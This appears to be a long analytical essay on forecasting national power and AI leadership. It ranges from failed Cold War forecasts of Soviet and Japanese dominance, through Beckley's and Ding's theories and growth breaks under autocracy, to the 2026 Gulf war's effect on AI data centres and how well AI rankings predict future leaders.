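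Both textbooks relied on a simple model in which every economy uses its resources efficiently and chooses only how to divide them. The Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output than the United States did, so the model predicted faster Soviet growth. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* instead blames the left-wing sympathies of Samuelson and his colleagues. Levy and Peart reply that Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left, were more careful because their textbooks described Soviet institutions in detail.

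The economist Brad DeLong has defended the forecasts of Soviet growth as reasonable growth theory, according to Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. On this view, a planned economy could be less efficient and still catch up through heavy investment, as long as its inefficiency did not get worse. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1994) explain that heavy investment failed because machines were a poor substitute for workers in the Soviet Union, so each additional machine added less and less output. Japan and South Korea had also grown by adding capital faster than output, but they did not face the same difficulty in replacing workers with machines. Soviet productivity growth fell from 6 percent a year in the 1950s to 1 percent in the 1980s, according to PONARS's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014).

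Government analysts corrected their view of Soviet growth long before textbooks were revised. In January 1964 the CIA reported that growth had dropped from between 6 and 10 percent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the drop, but growth recovered only to about 4 percent. Trachtenberg shows that specialists commonly knew of the slowdown by 1966, which contradicts Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's later accusation that the CIA had missed it for decades. The American economist Warren Nutter had concluded in 1962 that Soviet industry was falling further behind the West over the long run, according to *Paul Samuelson's repeated predictions of the Soviet Union economy catching up* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2015).

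In 1977 the CIA correctly predicted that Soviet economic growth would slow further. Growth fell in the late 1970s and again in the early 1980s. Newspapers reported the forecast at the time, but few people remember it. That year the CIA also forecast that the Soviet bloc would be importing oil by 1985, but the Soviet Union continued to export it.

### Japan and the Fifth Generation

By the 1980s American officials feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry added to these fears in 1982 by starting the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. The next year, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book presenting the project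 as a challenge to American leadership in computing.

The researchers planned to write knowledge down as logical statements and have many processors draw conclusions from them in parallel. They hoped people could then tell a computer what they wanted in ordinary language, and it would work out how to do it. Japan also wanted prestige, and Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who evaluated the project, recalled that the project's planners wanted to refute the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

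The Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. They built working parallel machines and a programming language and operating system for them. The fastest machines made more than 100 million logical inferences a second, at the bottom of the target range. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software.

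The machines did not understand ordinary language, though, and Japanese computer makers had little use for them. Commercial computers had become fast and cheap enough to run the same kinds of program. When the project ended in 1992, its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism from inside and outside Japan for having failed to reach "such grand goals", according to a *New York Times* report reproduced by San José State University. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the original plan the most valuable part of the project.

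Forecasters had better evidence about Japan's position in chips. Japanese firms overtook American ones in the mid-1980s, mainly in memory chips. Japan's economy ministry puts their share of world chip sales at 50.3 percent in 1988, against 36.8 percent for American firms. By 2019 the Japanese share had fallen to 10 percent and the American share had risen to 50.7 percent. South Korean firms had taken over much of the memory market, while American firms led in processors and in designing chips for others to manufacture.

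Japan's chip sales rose from roughly $23 billion in 1988 to $41 billion in 2019, slightly less than inflation, while the world market grew from about $45 billion to about $412 billion. Japan lost its lead because most of that growth came in products that its firms did not dominate. To predict this in 1988, a forecaster would have had to foresee which kinds of chips people would buy thirty years later.

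### Forecasts of China's rise

Early forecasts about China were more accurate. In August 2008 the consultancy Global Insight told the *Financial Times* that China would become the world's largest manufacturer in 2009, not in 2013 as it had previously expected. By the consultancy's own later figures, China passed the United States in 2010, so the revised forecast was a year too early and the original three years too late. China's share of world manufacturing has since risen from about 20 percent to nearly 30 percent.

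China's 2017 national AI plan set targets for the size of what the government calls the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030. Official estimates passed 500 billion yuan in 2022, three years before the 400 billion target fell due. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese officials set the target and Chinese institutes decide which firms count.

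Outside forecasts of Chinese AI research are a fairer test. In March 2019 Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the US-based Allen Institute for AI extended the trends in each country's share of highly cited AI papers. They expected China to pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, the top tenth in 2020, and the top hundredth by 2025. The forecast for the top tenth held up well. A count by the newspaper *Nikkei* and the publisher Elsevier found that in 2021 China produced about 70 percent more of these papers than the United States.

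China advanced more slowly among the very best-known papers. Stanford's 2025 AI Index credited the United States with 50 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023 and China with 34. This group is much smaller than the top 1%, so the result doesn't refute the forecast for 2025, but it shows that the answer depends on how narrowly one defines the best work.

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the bolder forecast that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He didn't name a measure. He was roughly right if judged by research papers, but on China's own Global AI Innovation Index the United States was still 18 points ahead in the 2025 data.

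Cady and Etzioni extrapolated past trends, as Samuelson had, and were mostly right. They forecast a share that had been rising steadily for decades, and only one to six years ahead, while Samuelson forecast up to 36 years ahead for an economy whose growth was already slowing.

### Beckley's case for net power

Two political scientists have tried to explain why the usual indicators made China, the Soviet Union and Japan look stronger than they were. Michael Beckley of Tufts University blames measures that count a country's total resources and ignore the cost of supporting its population. He mainly criticizes the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which researchers on wars and alliances have used since the 1960s. The index is the unweighted average of a country's shares of the world total on six indicators. Rough recent shares for China and the United States illustrate the calculation.

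| Indicator | China's share of world total | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 54% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 16% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Military spending | 12% | 37% |
| Average | 23% | 12% |

This index gives China nearly twice the capability of the United States, largely because China makes more than half of the world's steel. Four of the six indicators grow with population or heavy industry, and none measures whether an economy can make advanced chips or aircraft engines. The same index put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States from the early 1970s until shortly before the Soviet collapse.

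In his 2018 article *The Power of Nations*, Beckley proposed a net measure instead. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book, quotes him comparing it to a balance sheet, with liabilities subtracted from assets. A poor country with a billion people spends most of its output feeding, housing and policing them, and has little left for competing with other countries. Since nobody has good data on such costs for the past two centuries, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per head as a shortcut.

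Beckley's measure equals population times the square of income per head. A country with four times the people of another and half the income per head has twice the GDP but the same score. With GDP adjusted for price differences, China's economy was about 130 percent of America's in 2024, and its score was about 41 percent of America's. At market exchange rates, the figures were 64 percent and 10 percent.

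Beckley tested the measure on disputes and wars involving great powers over 200 years, and it predicted the winners more accurately than gross measures did. He also examined four long rivalries in which one side had more resources in total and the other had more per person: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia, and the United States and the Soviet Union. The side with more per person came out ahead in each. When he substituted his measure into statistical studies from leading journals, most of them fitted the data better.

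Beckley's formula fits the later part of the rivalry between Britain and China well but doesn't clearly predict how it began. With the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, the formula puts the two countries level in about 1850, by which time Britain had already won the First Opium War. By 1870 Britain scored about three times as high, although China's economy was nearly twice as large.

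The formula is also open to question. In *Why would GDP x GDP per capita be used as a measurement*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter agrees that military strength per person probably rises faster than income, but sees no particular reason for the exponent to be 2. The exponent matters for small rich countries, and so does the measure of GDP. Switzerland scores about three times as high as Russia at market exchange rates, but only about a quarter as high with adjusted prices. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, points out that low incomes can make it cheaper to build and staff armed forces, the reverse of what Beckley assumes.

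A larger economy does not guarantee success, whether analysts measure it in gross or net terms. Kitchen observes in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that the United States has extraordinary resources of every kind but has still struggled to achieve many of its foreign policy aims. It lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents that scored close to zero on both measures.

Beckley concluded in 2018 that most trends favoured the United States. At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from about 67 percent of America's in 2018 to 75 percent in 2021, then fell to 64 percent in 2024. But much of the fall came from American inflation and a weaker yuan, and China's official inflation-adjusted growth exceeded America's in each of those years. Lind argues in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that China's rise has already changed the balance of power. She and Beckley can agree on most of the figures,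 because a country can be a superpower while trailing the leader by a wide margin, as the Soviet Union did.

### Ding's case for the spread of technology

Beckley focuses on how much a country has, while Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University focuses more on how widely it uses new technology. Many scholars have held that countries become leading powers by dominating innovation in a few new industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view, that past leaders held "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

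In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use, matter more. They take decades to raise productivity across an economy because firms have to reorganise their work and train people. Ding therefore expects the country that spreads the technology fastest to gain the advantage, and he thinks the speed of that spread depends mostly on how many ordinary engineers the country trains. He makes the case with three industrial revolutions.

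Historians have often credited Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to its cotton mills. Ding instead emphasises iron machinery, which spread through many British industries because the country had plenty of mechanics. France had excellent scientists but fewer people who could build and maintain machines. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, yet the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to American machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

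Japan is the third case, and Ding's theory explains why forecasters got it wrong. They looked at chip and television sales, where Japan was strong. But Japanese offices and service firms adopted computers more slowly than American ones, and American universities trained far more software engineers. Japan never overtook the United States in productivity. An analyst in 1985 would have made a better forecast by counting computers in use instead of chips sold.

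The theory has limits, some of which Ding accepts. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said he was asking how technology made Britain the leader in productivity, assuming that technology drove its rise, and was not offering a complete explanation of that rise. That leaves out military power, where leading a single industry can matter a great deal. Germany's lead in chemistry didn't make it the richest country, but its chemists' method of making ammonia from air let it keep producing explosives during the First World War after the British navy cut off its nitrate imports.

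Ding's three cases also have other explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal, oil and iron ore, so it might have overtaken Britain even with fewer engineers. Japan's growth slowed after a property and share-price bubble burst around 1990, and its workforce began to shrink soon afterwards. Three cases are too few to separate these causes from the spread of technology. Ding also chose his general-purpose technologies knowing which ones had turned out to be important.

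Beckley's argument counts against ranking countries in AI by their total papers or patents, which favours populous countries. Ding's counts against ranking them by who builds the best models, since he cares more about how many firms use AI and how many engineers can install it. A readiness index comes closer to measuring this, if its scores predict adoption.

### What famous failures leave out

Samuelson's forecasts are famous because they were wrong. Economists who said in 1961 that the United States would still have a larger economy than the Soviet Union in 2000 get little attention, so a casual count can greatly overstate how often forecasts fail. Suppose forecasters made 100 predictions and 70 came true. If people remember half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they remember 15 failures and 7 successes, and conclude that about two-thirds of forecasts fail when the true figure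 is 30 percent. Forecasts about China are also a biased sample, since people remember them partly because China did rise.

A forecast can also fail because people act on it, and such reactions may have made the forecasts of Soviet and Japanese dominance somewhat less accurate. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the narrowing gap with the Soviet economy and an alleged missile gap, and once in office he adopted policies to speed up growth. The American economy grew by 5.7 percent a year in the four years after he took over, compared with 2.8 percent in Eisenhower's second term. Trachtenberg attributes only part of the increase to policy. The US government responded to Japan's lead in chips by negotiating a trade agreement in 1986 and helping to fund a research consortium, Sematech, in 1987.

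The remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, he found that the experts did worse than simple rules such as assuming that the present situation or the recent trend would continue. Extrapolation did badly in the Soviet forecasts, but Samuelson's dates were 10 to 36 years away, while most of Tetlock's questions looked only a few years ahead.

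## How do wars and political decisions break a growth trend?

Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly grew for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers use Brazil to show that smooth forecasts miss growth breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in growth. Many people in 1980 thought Brazil might have a recession, but nobody was predicting two decades of stagnation. Because of regression to the mean, forecasters can expect fast growers to slow down on average, but many of the countries behind that average slowed abruptly.

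Pritchett and several co-authors looked for breaks by dividing each country's income history at the dates that best fitted the data. By this method, France and the United States have no breaks, while Argentina has four. Of the 28 booms of more than 6 percent a year, 21 had ended by 2010. Growth sped up after two of those 21, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991, and fell after the other 19.

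| Country | Boom | Growth per year in the boom | Growth per year in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon | 1968–76 | 9.3% | −2.7% |
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Jordan | 1974–82 | 8.2% | −4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Thailand | 1987–95 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Politics did not cause all of these breaks. Gabon sells oil, Ireland had a banking crash, and Japan had already copied much of what it could from richer countries.

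Fast-growing countries are much more likely to have a downward break in growth. Pritchett and Summers estimated the chance that a country is at or near such a break in a given year. At China's 2011 income, the chance was 4.5 percent for a country with average growth and 14.4 percent for one growing as fast as China. Income mattered far less. Even at $20,000 per head, roughly the riskiest level, the chance for a country with average growth was only 5.7 percent, which is weak support for a "middle-income trap".

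Fast-growing countries can slow down more sharply, partly because they have more growth to lose. If growth fell by four percentage points, a country growing by 2 percent a year would go into a long depression, while one growing by 8 percent would still outpace most of the world. Booms also tend to depend on something that can end quickly, such as a high export price, easy foreign credit or a friendly government.

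Forecasters rarely predict the end of a growth trend. Pritchett and Summers believe that since 1950 the consensus forecast has never predicted an American recession a year ahead, although one has come every five or six years.

### Autocracy and the range of outcomes

Pritchett and Summers think China's boom is at extra risk because of how Chinese companies deal with the state. Where courts are weak, a company's profits may depend on an understanding with particular officials. If the officials keep their word, a favoured company can be safer and more profitable than a typical company in a rich country, so investment can grow very fast. But the understanding lasts only as long as those officials have power. When they lose it, investors may stop spending until they know whom to deal with next. The economist Raymond Fisman found that the share prices of companies connected to Indonesia's President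 Soeharto moved with news about his health.

Researchers have found only a weak and unreliable link between democracy and average growth, but a clearer one between autocracy and volatile growth. Pritchett and Summers compared countries' growth with their scores on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Countries with lower scores tended to have larger gaps in growth between their best and worst ten-year periods.

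A forecaster should therefore give an autocracy a wider range, without necessarily lowering the central forecast. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy are both forecast to grow 4 percent a year, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point for the democracy and 2.5 points for the autocracy. The chance of growth below 1 percent is about one in a thousand for the democracy and more than one in ten for the autocracy.

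Some of the extra volatility may come from poverty or dependence on oil rather than from autocracy itself, since autocracies are often poor or dependent on oil and either can make growth unstable. Their statistics are also less trustworthy. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent. If they exaggerate most in good years, their booms will look bigger than they were.

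Growth can also slow after a country moves towards democracy. Pritchett and Summers list 22 large moves towards democracy in countries that had been growing faster than average, and growth slowed after every one except South Korea's in 1987. On average it fell from 4.8 percent a year to 1.3. But they picked countries that had been growing fast, so most would have slowed anyway. With a world average of 2 percent and a persistence coefficient of 0.3, we would expect growth of about 2.8 percent without any political change. This expected slowdown accounts for about 2 points of the 3.5-point fall.

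Other events explain some of the remaining 1.5 points. Seven of the 22 cases are Latin American countries that became more democratic between 1978 and 1989, around the time of the region's debt crisis. Another is Iran in 1979, where growth fell from 7.1 percent to 0.1 percent after a revolution and during a long war with Iraq.

### When a leader dies in office

It is hard to measure how much a leader affects growth, because economic trouble often causes the change of leader. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so they compared growth in the years before and after each one.

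"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether a country's growth changes more than usual after its leader dies in office of natural causes or in an accident. The test looks for change in either direction because a successor can be better or worse. Growth did change more than usual, and Jones and Olken estimated that replacing a leader with one who is better by one standard deviation raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest in autocracies, particularly those without political parties or a legislature to limit the leader. They found no clear effect in democracies.

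China is the best-known case. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and Pritchett and Summers estimate that China's growth rose from 4.3 to 7.6 percent a year starting in 1977. Nobody extrapolating China's growth in 1975 could have known when Mao would die or what his successors would do.

Fifty-seven deaths are a small sample, and fewer still were in autocracies with no checks on the leader. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later tried to estimate how much individual leaders contributed to growth. They found a statistically clear effect, good or bad, for only a small minority, and average growth during a leader's time in office was a poor guide to that leader's contribution. Their result is compatible with Jones and Olken's, since leaders can matter as a group even if the data are too noisy to show which ones did. But it means a forecaster can't simply credit a boom to the current ruler and expect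 it to last as long as the ruler does.

### The Gulf before and after the strikes

Rulers with few checks on their power can also commit money quickly, and by early 2026 the Gulf monarchies had committed a great deal to AI. Stanford's two 2024 rankings placed the United Arab Emirates fourth or fifth in the world for 2023. The TRG Datacenters ranking, which counted planned clusters as finished, placed it second for computing power. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the technology commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates at about $2.5 trillion. That is more than the three countries' combined annual GDP, which means much of it was a long-term pledge.

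Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh, and Nvidia was to supply up to 600,000 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The three countries planned 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity between them, at least half of it on a single 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), the Emirates had the most data-centre capacity of any Gulf state in 2026, with 476 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity planned for the campus.

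The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. CSIS reports that three were hit, as does Tony Pan's World Economic Forum opinion article *What war in the Middle East means for AI*, which cites Reuters. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), written for the Middle East Institute, puts the number at two. Banking and payments failed in parts of the region, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work elsewhere.

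Iran then published a list of 29 technology sites it considered legitimate targets, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Pan calls the Amazon strikes the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war, but Soliman points out that Russia and Ukraine had both done so. The strikes were the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's services.

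Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Iraq and Kuwait lost about 6.7 million barrels a day of oil exports. According to CSIS, Goldman Sachs projected that a long conflict could shrink GDP by as much as 14 percent in Qatar and Kuwait, about 5 percent in the Emirates and 3 percent in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can send some of their oil through pipelines that bypass the strait, which probably explains much of the difference.

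The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on April 8, but in late May Soliman still described the war as unfinished. By then the American cloud companies had said little about their Gulf projects, and some were waiting to see what happened. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed that its data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead.

The most important change came in September, when *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Emirates was quietly revising the 5-gigawatt project. The Reuters story cited six people familiar with the matter. According to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, the government was replacing a single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

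| Project | Before the war | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts on one site | Government splitting it into smaller, protected sites (September 2026) |
| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts still due to open in 2026 (October 2026) |
| Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign fund | $20 billion of data centres | Going ahead (spring 2026) |

The 200 megawatts reported in EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* are 4 percent of the full plan. Spreading the rest across several sites makes it harder to destroy but doesn't reduce the electricity it needs. The full plan could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

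### A delay or a lasting change?

Pan expects the war to cause a lasting slowdown but not to end the Gulf's AI ambitions. He argues that lenders and companies will remember the strikes after peace returns, so they will prefer places where data centres are easier to protect and insure.

CSIS takes a position between Pan's and Soliman's. It agrees that investors no longer see the Gulf as unusually stable, but it expects the Gulf governments to respond by keeping more distance from Washington rather than giving up on technology.

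Soliman argues that the Gulf still has the patient government money, cheap energy and location close to South Asia and East Africa that attracted AI companies. He also points to Taiwan and South Korea, which built strong industries while living under threat, but these are two successes picked in hindsight. People called Lebanon the Switzerland of the Middle East until war broke out there. Pritchett and Summers take this example from the writer Nassim Taleb, who noted that experts had many convincing explanations for Lebanon's success before the war, and as many for its failure afterwards.

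Soliman finds air defence reassuring. By May 6 Iran had launched 5,208 drones and the defenders had stopped about 95 percent of them, but 253 got through. If each drone has a 5 percent chance of reaching its target, an attacker who sends 20 at one data centre has a 64 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

Cheap energy is only a small advantage in AI, since electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) includes an estimate that powering an Nvidia H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000. If the chip costs $40,000, an extra 2.5 percentage points a year in interest and insurance would cost as much as all its electricity. Pan's higher risk premium could therefore cancel the benefit of even free power. Energy may not be cheap in the Emirates anyway, since Epoch AI cites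 a researcher who found that it costs more there than in the United States.

The Gulf's location is also a weaker advantage. Soliman compares the Gulf with Virginia, which is much further from Indian users, but a company worried about delays could build in India.

The best argument for Soliman's side is that Gulf governments often fund these projects themselves, so they can accept a risk that a bank would refuse. But his evidence for their commitment comes largely from Gulf officials, who have an incentive to sound confident. The funding also depends on oil income, which the closure of the strait reduced. Epoch AI thinks that losing Gulf investment in AI companies could matter more than losing Gulf data centres, though it judged in April that neither would slow the worldwide growth of compute much. It doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data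 centres.

Even a delay would reduce a country's share of the world's AI compute, because the total stock more than doubles in a year. If a country added nothing for a year, its share would fall by more than half, and it would have to grow faster than the rest of the world for a while to regain its old share.

It is too early to know whether 2026 was a growth break for the Gulf or only a bad year. Pritchett and Summers' method needs at least eight years of data after a break, so it could not identify a 2026 break until about 2034. AI rankings are also slow to reflect such events. The latest Stanford data are for 2024, before the war, and the IMF's AI readiness index has no measure of military risk.

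### Who would lose most from a chip shortage?

A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would be a far larger shock than the war in the Gulf. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war there between the United States and China would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of GDP, in the first year, with losses of 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026).

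In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supply as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the report, traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He modelled a shock to Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese economies.

Input-output tables are useful because most industries buy chips indirectly. Suppose chips make up 20 percent of the cost of an electronic control unit, and control units make up 10 percent of the cost of a car. A carmaker that never buys a chip still spends 2 percent of its costs on them. Economists do this calculation for all industries at once:

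total output needed = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand

Here A is a table of how much each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up every step in the chain, including the chips in the machines that make the control units. A country is more exposed if industries that use many chips make up more of its economy, and China assembles much of the world's electronics.

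The simplest version of the method assumes that companies use inputs in fixed proportions, with no substitutes. This can exaggerate the damage, since the most profitable users can outbid the rest in a shortage. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling, and the closure of Hormuz blocked those exports. Epoch AI still expected chip production to continue, because chipmakers could pay more for helium than other buyers. Similarly, electricity cost the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC less than 3 percent of its revenue in 2024, so electricity prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production.

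Counting inputs by value can also hide a country's dependence on a supplier, because a factory can stop for lack of a cheap input. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China supplies only a little over 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. But it has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips.

China's economy is more exposed, but its AI industry wouldn't necessarily suffer more. American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwanese suppliers. China makes some of its own AI chips, which ChinaTalk estimates provide about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use.

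If Taiwan stopped exporting, the United States would therefore lose a larger part of its new supply. But it would keep the chips it already has, and its lead over China is about seven to one, according to customs data. Chinese factories would need years to close that gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A long blockade would mostly preserve the American lead rather than reverse it.

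### Shocks that governments inflict on themselves

Governments also damage their own industries. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares two days before the sale was due to raise more than $34 billion. Over the next two years they fined Ant's sister company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, removed the taxi app Didi from app stores days after it listed its shares in New York, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022.

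Regulators caused only part of the fall in the share price. American technology shares also fell by about a third in 2022 as interest rates rose, and China had lockdowns and a property crisis at the same time. Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol and colleagues better isolated the effect of regulation by comparing start-ups in the lines of business covered by China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for online platforms with start-ups in other lines. Venture investment fell in the covered lines relative to the others.

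Another widely quoted figure is much less reliable. Using data from the research company IT Juzi, the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the number of new Chinese start-ups had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Such databases often add companies years after they start, so the most recent count tends to be too low.

The crackdown did not stop China from building AI models. Alibaba's Qwen models became some of the most widely used open models in the world, and a Chinese hedge fund founded DeepSeek in 2023, soon after the campaign wound down. Officials had mostly targeted consumer internet companies and continued to encourage work on AI and chips. They also changed course, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading technology entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Officials had the discretion to halt Ant's share sale overnight and later to welcome Ma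 back, so the next change of policy is hard to predict.

American policy also changed abruptly in 2025. The Trump administration cancelled more than a thousand grants from the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, and proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. But Congress funded the agency for 2026 at close to its previous level. This fits Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter less where a legislature can block their plans, though the cancelled grants show that a president can change a lot before Congress acts.

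The administration also paused new student visa interviews for about three weeks that spring, and in September it imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. In a survey by the Institute of International Education, the number of new international students at American universities fell by 17 percent that autumn. The total number of international students fell by only 1 percent, because most were already enrolled.

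Earlier changes in US policy give some idea of the longer-term effects. The economist Britta Glennon found that when the annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, multinational companies that relied on the visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States then rose by about 75 percent, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

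The effects on AI will take longer to measure. A student who stayed away in 2025 would have finished a doctorate in about 2030 or 2031, so counts of AI researchers will show little of the change before then.

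## Can an AI ranking predict who will lead in ten years?

GDP growth rates regress to the mean, but this does not make it impossible to project today's AI ranking ten years ahead. National AI capability does not follow GDP growth closely, and projection would be possible even if it did.

Most rankings order countries by their current level of AI capability, and in economic history levels have lasted far longer than growth rates. A challenger's rapid growth may fade before it catches up, so regression to the mean makes it more likely that the leader will stay ahead.

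The link between growth and AI capability is also weak, so forecasting AI leadership requires evidence about AI itself. India's economy grew about as fast as China's from 2013 to 2023, by official figures, but it has not trained frontier models on a similar scale. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database. Poleg's chart leaves out models without a compute estimate, but these are unlikely to include an Indian effort as large as China's.

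### How well have past leads held up?

To measure a ranking's predictive validity, a forecaster compares its errors with those of a simple rule such as "nothing changes":

skill = 1 − (ranking's average error / average error of "nothing changes")

Suppose a forecaster uses a 2018 ranking to predict each country's share of the world's notable AI models in 2023 and misses by 4 percentage points on average. If repeating the 2018 shares would have missed by 5 points, the ranking's skill, the fraction by which it reduces the error, is 0.2. If repeating them would have missed by only 3, the skill is −0.33, and the forecaster would have done better without the ranking. A ranking can correlate strongly with later results and still have no skill, because earlier results usually correlate with them too.

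Published tests of this kind, called back-tests, are rare for AI rankings, if any exist. A ten-year back-test isn't possible yet because Stanford's yearly data start in 2017. The first one would need data for 2027, which will probably appear in late 2028.

The shorter record favours a forecast of no change, at least for first place. Fattorini and colleagues put the United States first in every year from 2018 to 2023, and Stanford's next edition also put it first for 2024. The wording suggests that another country came first in 2017. If so, a forecast of no change made that year would have been wrong by 2018. Fattorini and colleagues also applied weights chosen in 2024 to every year, so the series ranks earlier years in hindsight, not as a forecaster would have seen them at the time.

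Six years without a change of leader are also too few to support a ten-year forecast. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has held for n years and we know nothing else, the chance that it holds for another m years is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). For six years and then ten more, that is 7/17, or 41 percent. The true chance is probably higher, since Stanford gives the United States about twice China's score. But that higher estimate depends on the size of the lead and what might erode it, and the track record adds little.

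Models show the same pattern over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A 2023 forecast that the United States would stay several months ahead would have been right.

Supercomputing is the main counterexample. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, traditionally among the leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025. The main cause was the rise of large technology companies, most of them American. Leading machines of the 2010s often belonged to governments and universities. From 2019 to 2025, the private share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 to 80 percent because private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.8-fold, according to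 Epoch AI.

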